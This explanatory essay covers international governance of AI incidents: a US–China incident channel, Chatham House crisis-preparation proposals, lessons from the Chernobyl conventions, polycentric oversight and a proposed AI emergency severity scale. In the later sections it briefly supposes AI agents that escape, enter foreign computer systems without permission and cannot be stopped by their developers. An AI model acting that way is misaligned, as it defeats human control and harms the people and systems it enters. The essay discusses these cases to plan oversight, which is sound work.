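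In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House announcement calls these "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese announcement calls them AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Xinhua's report mentions neither a definition of an incident nor a deadline for reporting one. Unless the governments agree on these, each will decide for itself when to use the channel.

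### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at Chatham House, a British policy institute, doubt that governments will agree on much more than this before a disaster. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), they argue that the main parties' interests make binding coordination nearly impossible. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights. Many other countries want access to American or Chinese technology, so they avoid strict rules that might endanger that access.

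A crisis could change this by making inaction more costly than cooperation. It shortens deadlines and makes vetoes harder to defend, but only until attention moves elsewhere. The researchers therefore want governments and companies to prepare the tools beforehand. They recommend:

- **Draft treaties.** Governments would settle the purpose, main duties and wording in advance, with separate parts they could choose from to fit the crisis, and "red lines" that activate certain procedures.
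- **A crisis role for the AI institutes.** National institutes would get formal duties and funding for emergencies. Their network would host rapid-response teams, starting with allied countries that already share intelligence.
- **Emergency powers at home.** Preset conditions would activate temporary powers to demand data and restrict systems, subject to judicial limits and public scrutiny.
- **Technical controls.** Developers would build in ways to block dangerous outputs or shut a system down.
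- **Private channels.** Officials, technical experts and companies would know whom to call and what they could share.
- **Joint investigations and exercises.** Countries would practise agreeing on what had happened and how to explain it to the public.
- **Help for poorer countries.** International bodies would help them prepare, so that richer countries did not write all the rules after a crisis.

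Wilkinson and colleagues base their argument on the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. In 2008 central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond, and the crisis hurt all the major economies at once. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain strengthened its national response afterwards, but few international rules followed because no institution had jurisdiction. During COVID-19, governments fought over blame and vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice.

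Three crises are too few to show which conditions are necessary. Even a good draft also needs political support, which can take years. The American draft on hydrofluorocarbons that the researchers cite was ready years before the Kigali agreement of 2016. They call their approach "explicitly second-best", since it would be better to agree before anyone was hurt. The approach would also come too late if the first disaster were irreversible.

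### What governments agreed after Chernobyl

The 1986 nuclear conventions are a good test of the argument because Cold War rivals agreed on them within five months of the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation on the morning of 28 April, and the Soviet government announced the accident only that evening.

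| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 1986 | The reactor explodes |
| 21 July – 15 August 1986 | Government experts draft two conventions in Vienna |
| 26 September 1986 | Governments adopt both |
| 27 October 1986 | The notification convention takes effect |
| 26 February 1987 | The assistance convention takes effect |

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to notify others "forthwith" if an accident may send significant radiation across a border. It must tell the countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear energy. It must then supply details such as the accident's time, place and likely cause, and keep those details up to date. Each country must name a contact point that is available at all hours.

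The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency lets a country ask others for experts and equipment, directly or through the IAEA. A country that receives a request must decide promptly whether it can help, and it may refuse. The requesting country normally directs the work on its territory. The convention also has rules on costs, legal immunity and compensation claims, which could otherwise delay a rescue team at the border.

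Preparation helped. The IAEA already existed, and the experts in Vienna could build on the guidelines it had published on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Each convention also needed only three countries to bring it into force. This experience supports the Chatham House recommendation for draft treaties. But Chernobyl fits less well with the researchers' view that agreement is most likely when a crisis harms all the major powers equally. The Soviet Union suffered far more than the United States, and everyone knew the reactor was Soviet.

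Governments may have agreed quickly because the conventions required so little of them. Neither sets safety standards for reactors, allows foreign inspectors to enter a plant uninvited or gives anyone the power to shut one down. The notification convention has no deadline in hours, no numerical threshold for "significant" radiation and no penalty for failing to report. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. Governments didn't adopt a separate convention on reactor safety until 1994. It took effect in 1996, and the last reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000.

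The lack of enforcement mattered in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied being the source, and no country reported an accident under the convention.

A similar convention for AI would still have helped Australia, where news of the Medicare breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. But private companies own most frontier models, whereas the Soviet state owned its reactors. A government cannot notify others of an incident that developers have not reported to it, so a treaty would depend on reporting laws in each country. Governments would also find it harder to decide whom to warn. Officials can predict from the wind where radiation will spread, but an AI agent can enter computers in Ohio, Poland and Australia on the same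 day.

### Several centres that can act

If no world body will soon be able to stop a dangerous AI system, several national bodies may have to do so separately. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied arrangements of this kind, known as polycentric governance, in which several centres make decisions independently but take account of one another. Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues used the idea in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas served by many local governments.

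Reformers wanted to merge local governments within metropolitan areas to avoid duplication. Elinor Ostrom and colleagues tested whether merging would help by studying the police in 80 metropolitan areas. Areas with many independent forces on patrol used their resources more efficiently. But the areas that did best also had few organisations running radio communications and crime laboratories, so some services worked better when the forces shared them.

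For AI, the main advantage of several centres is that one can act when another misses the danger, lacks staff or comes under political pressure. In the WannaCry attack, for example, an independent researcher stopped the spread by registering a domain name, without waiting for any government to approve a plan. The drawback is more false alarms, as with reviewers who each hold a veto. At the error rates in the five-reviewer example, three independent authorities would catch 97% of dangerous systems but object to 27% of safe ones.

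The authorities may be less independent than they appear. In June 2026 an American order led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide, whereas a foreign regulator could have done little more than keep them out of its own market. The White House's request in the autumn to withhold new models from British testers also shows that one government can cut off the evidence another relies on.

Governments may also issue conflicting orders. If an AI agent escapes, one government might tell the developer to delete every copy at once, another might demand an intact copy for its investigators, and a third might want the model to keep running in its hospitals. Governments could agree beforehand that a developer must follow the strictest temporary order for 72 hours, but preserve the evidence and exempt a published list of essential services. A government would need the others' agreement to extend a worldwide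 stop beyond that period.

A shared contact point for AI authorities would take calls at all hours, identify the countries affected and tell each authority what the others had ordered. Governments could accept it more easily than a world regulator because it would not have to make decisions.

Common severity levels would let officials in different countries understand a warning in the same way. The nuclear industry has used a scale from 1 to 7 since 1990, but each country rates its own accidents. Japan raised the Fukushima accident of March 2011 from level 5 to level 7 only a month after it began. An AI scale for emergencies should therefore depend on events that people can observe immediately, for example:

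| Level | Event | What authorities could do without further permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent enters one outside system without permission | Notify the affected country and preserve the logs |
| 2 | Agents enter systems in several countries, or someone steals a model's weights | Warn all members, share technical evidence and begin joint tests |
| 3 | The developer cannot stop a system that is doing serious damage | Send experts and restrict the system for 72 hours under national law |

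The last column is advance authorisation, meaning that governments decide before an emergency what their officials may do in one. Without it, the contact point could forward a warning within minutes, but the institute receiving it might then wait days for a minister's approval. Most governments would have to pass a law to allow the restrictions at level 3, and some would refuse. Those that refused could still authorise sharing evidence at level 2.

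Authorities could use the same method to permit something quickly. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that an auditor could let a developer use a new model before its waiting period ends, but only to respond to a specific emergency. For example, a repaired model might help counter one that is already causing damage. The body that sets the rules would then have a fixed number of days to confirm or revoke the permission.
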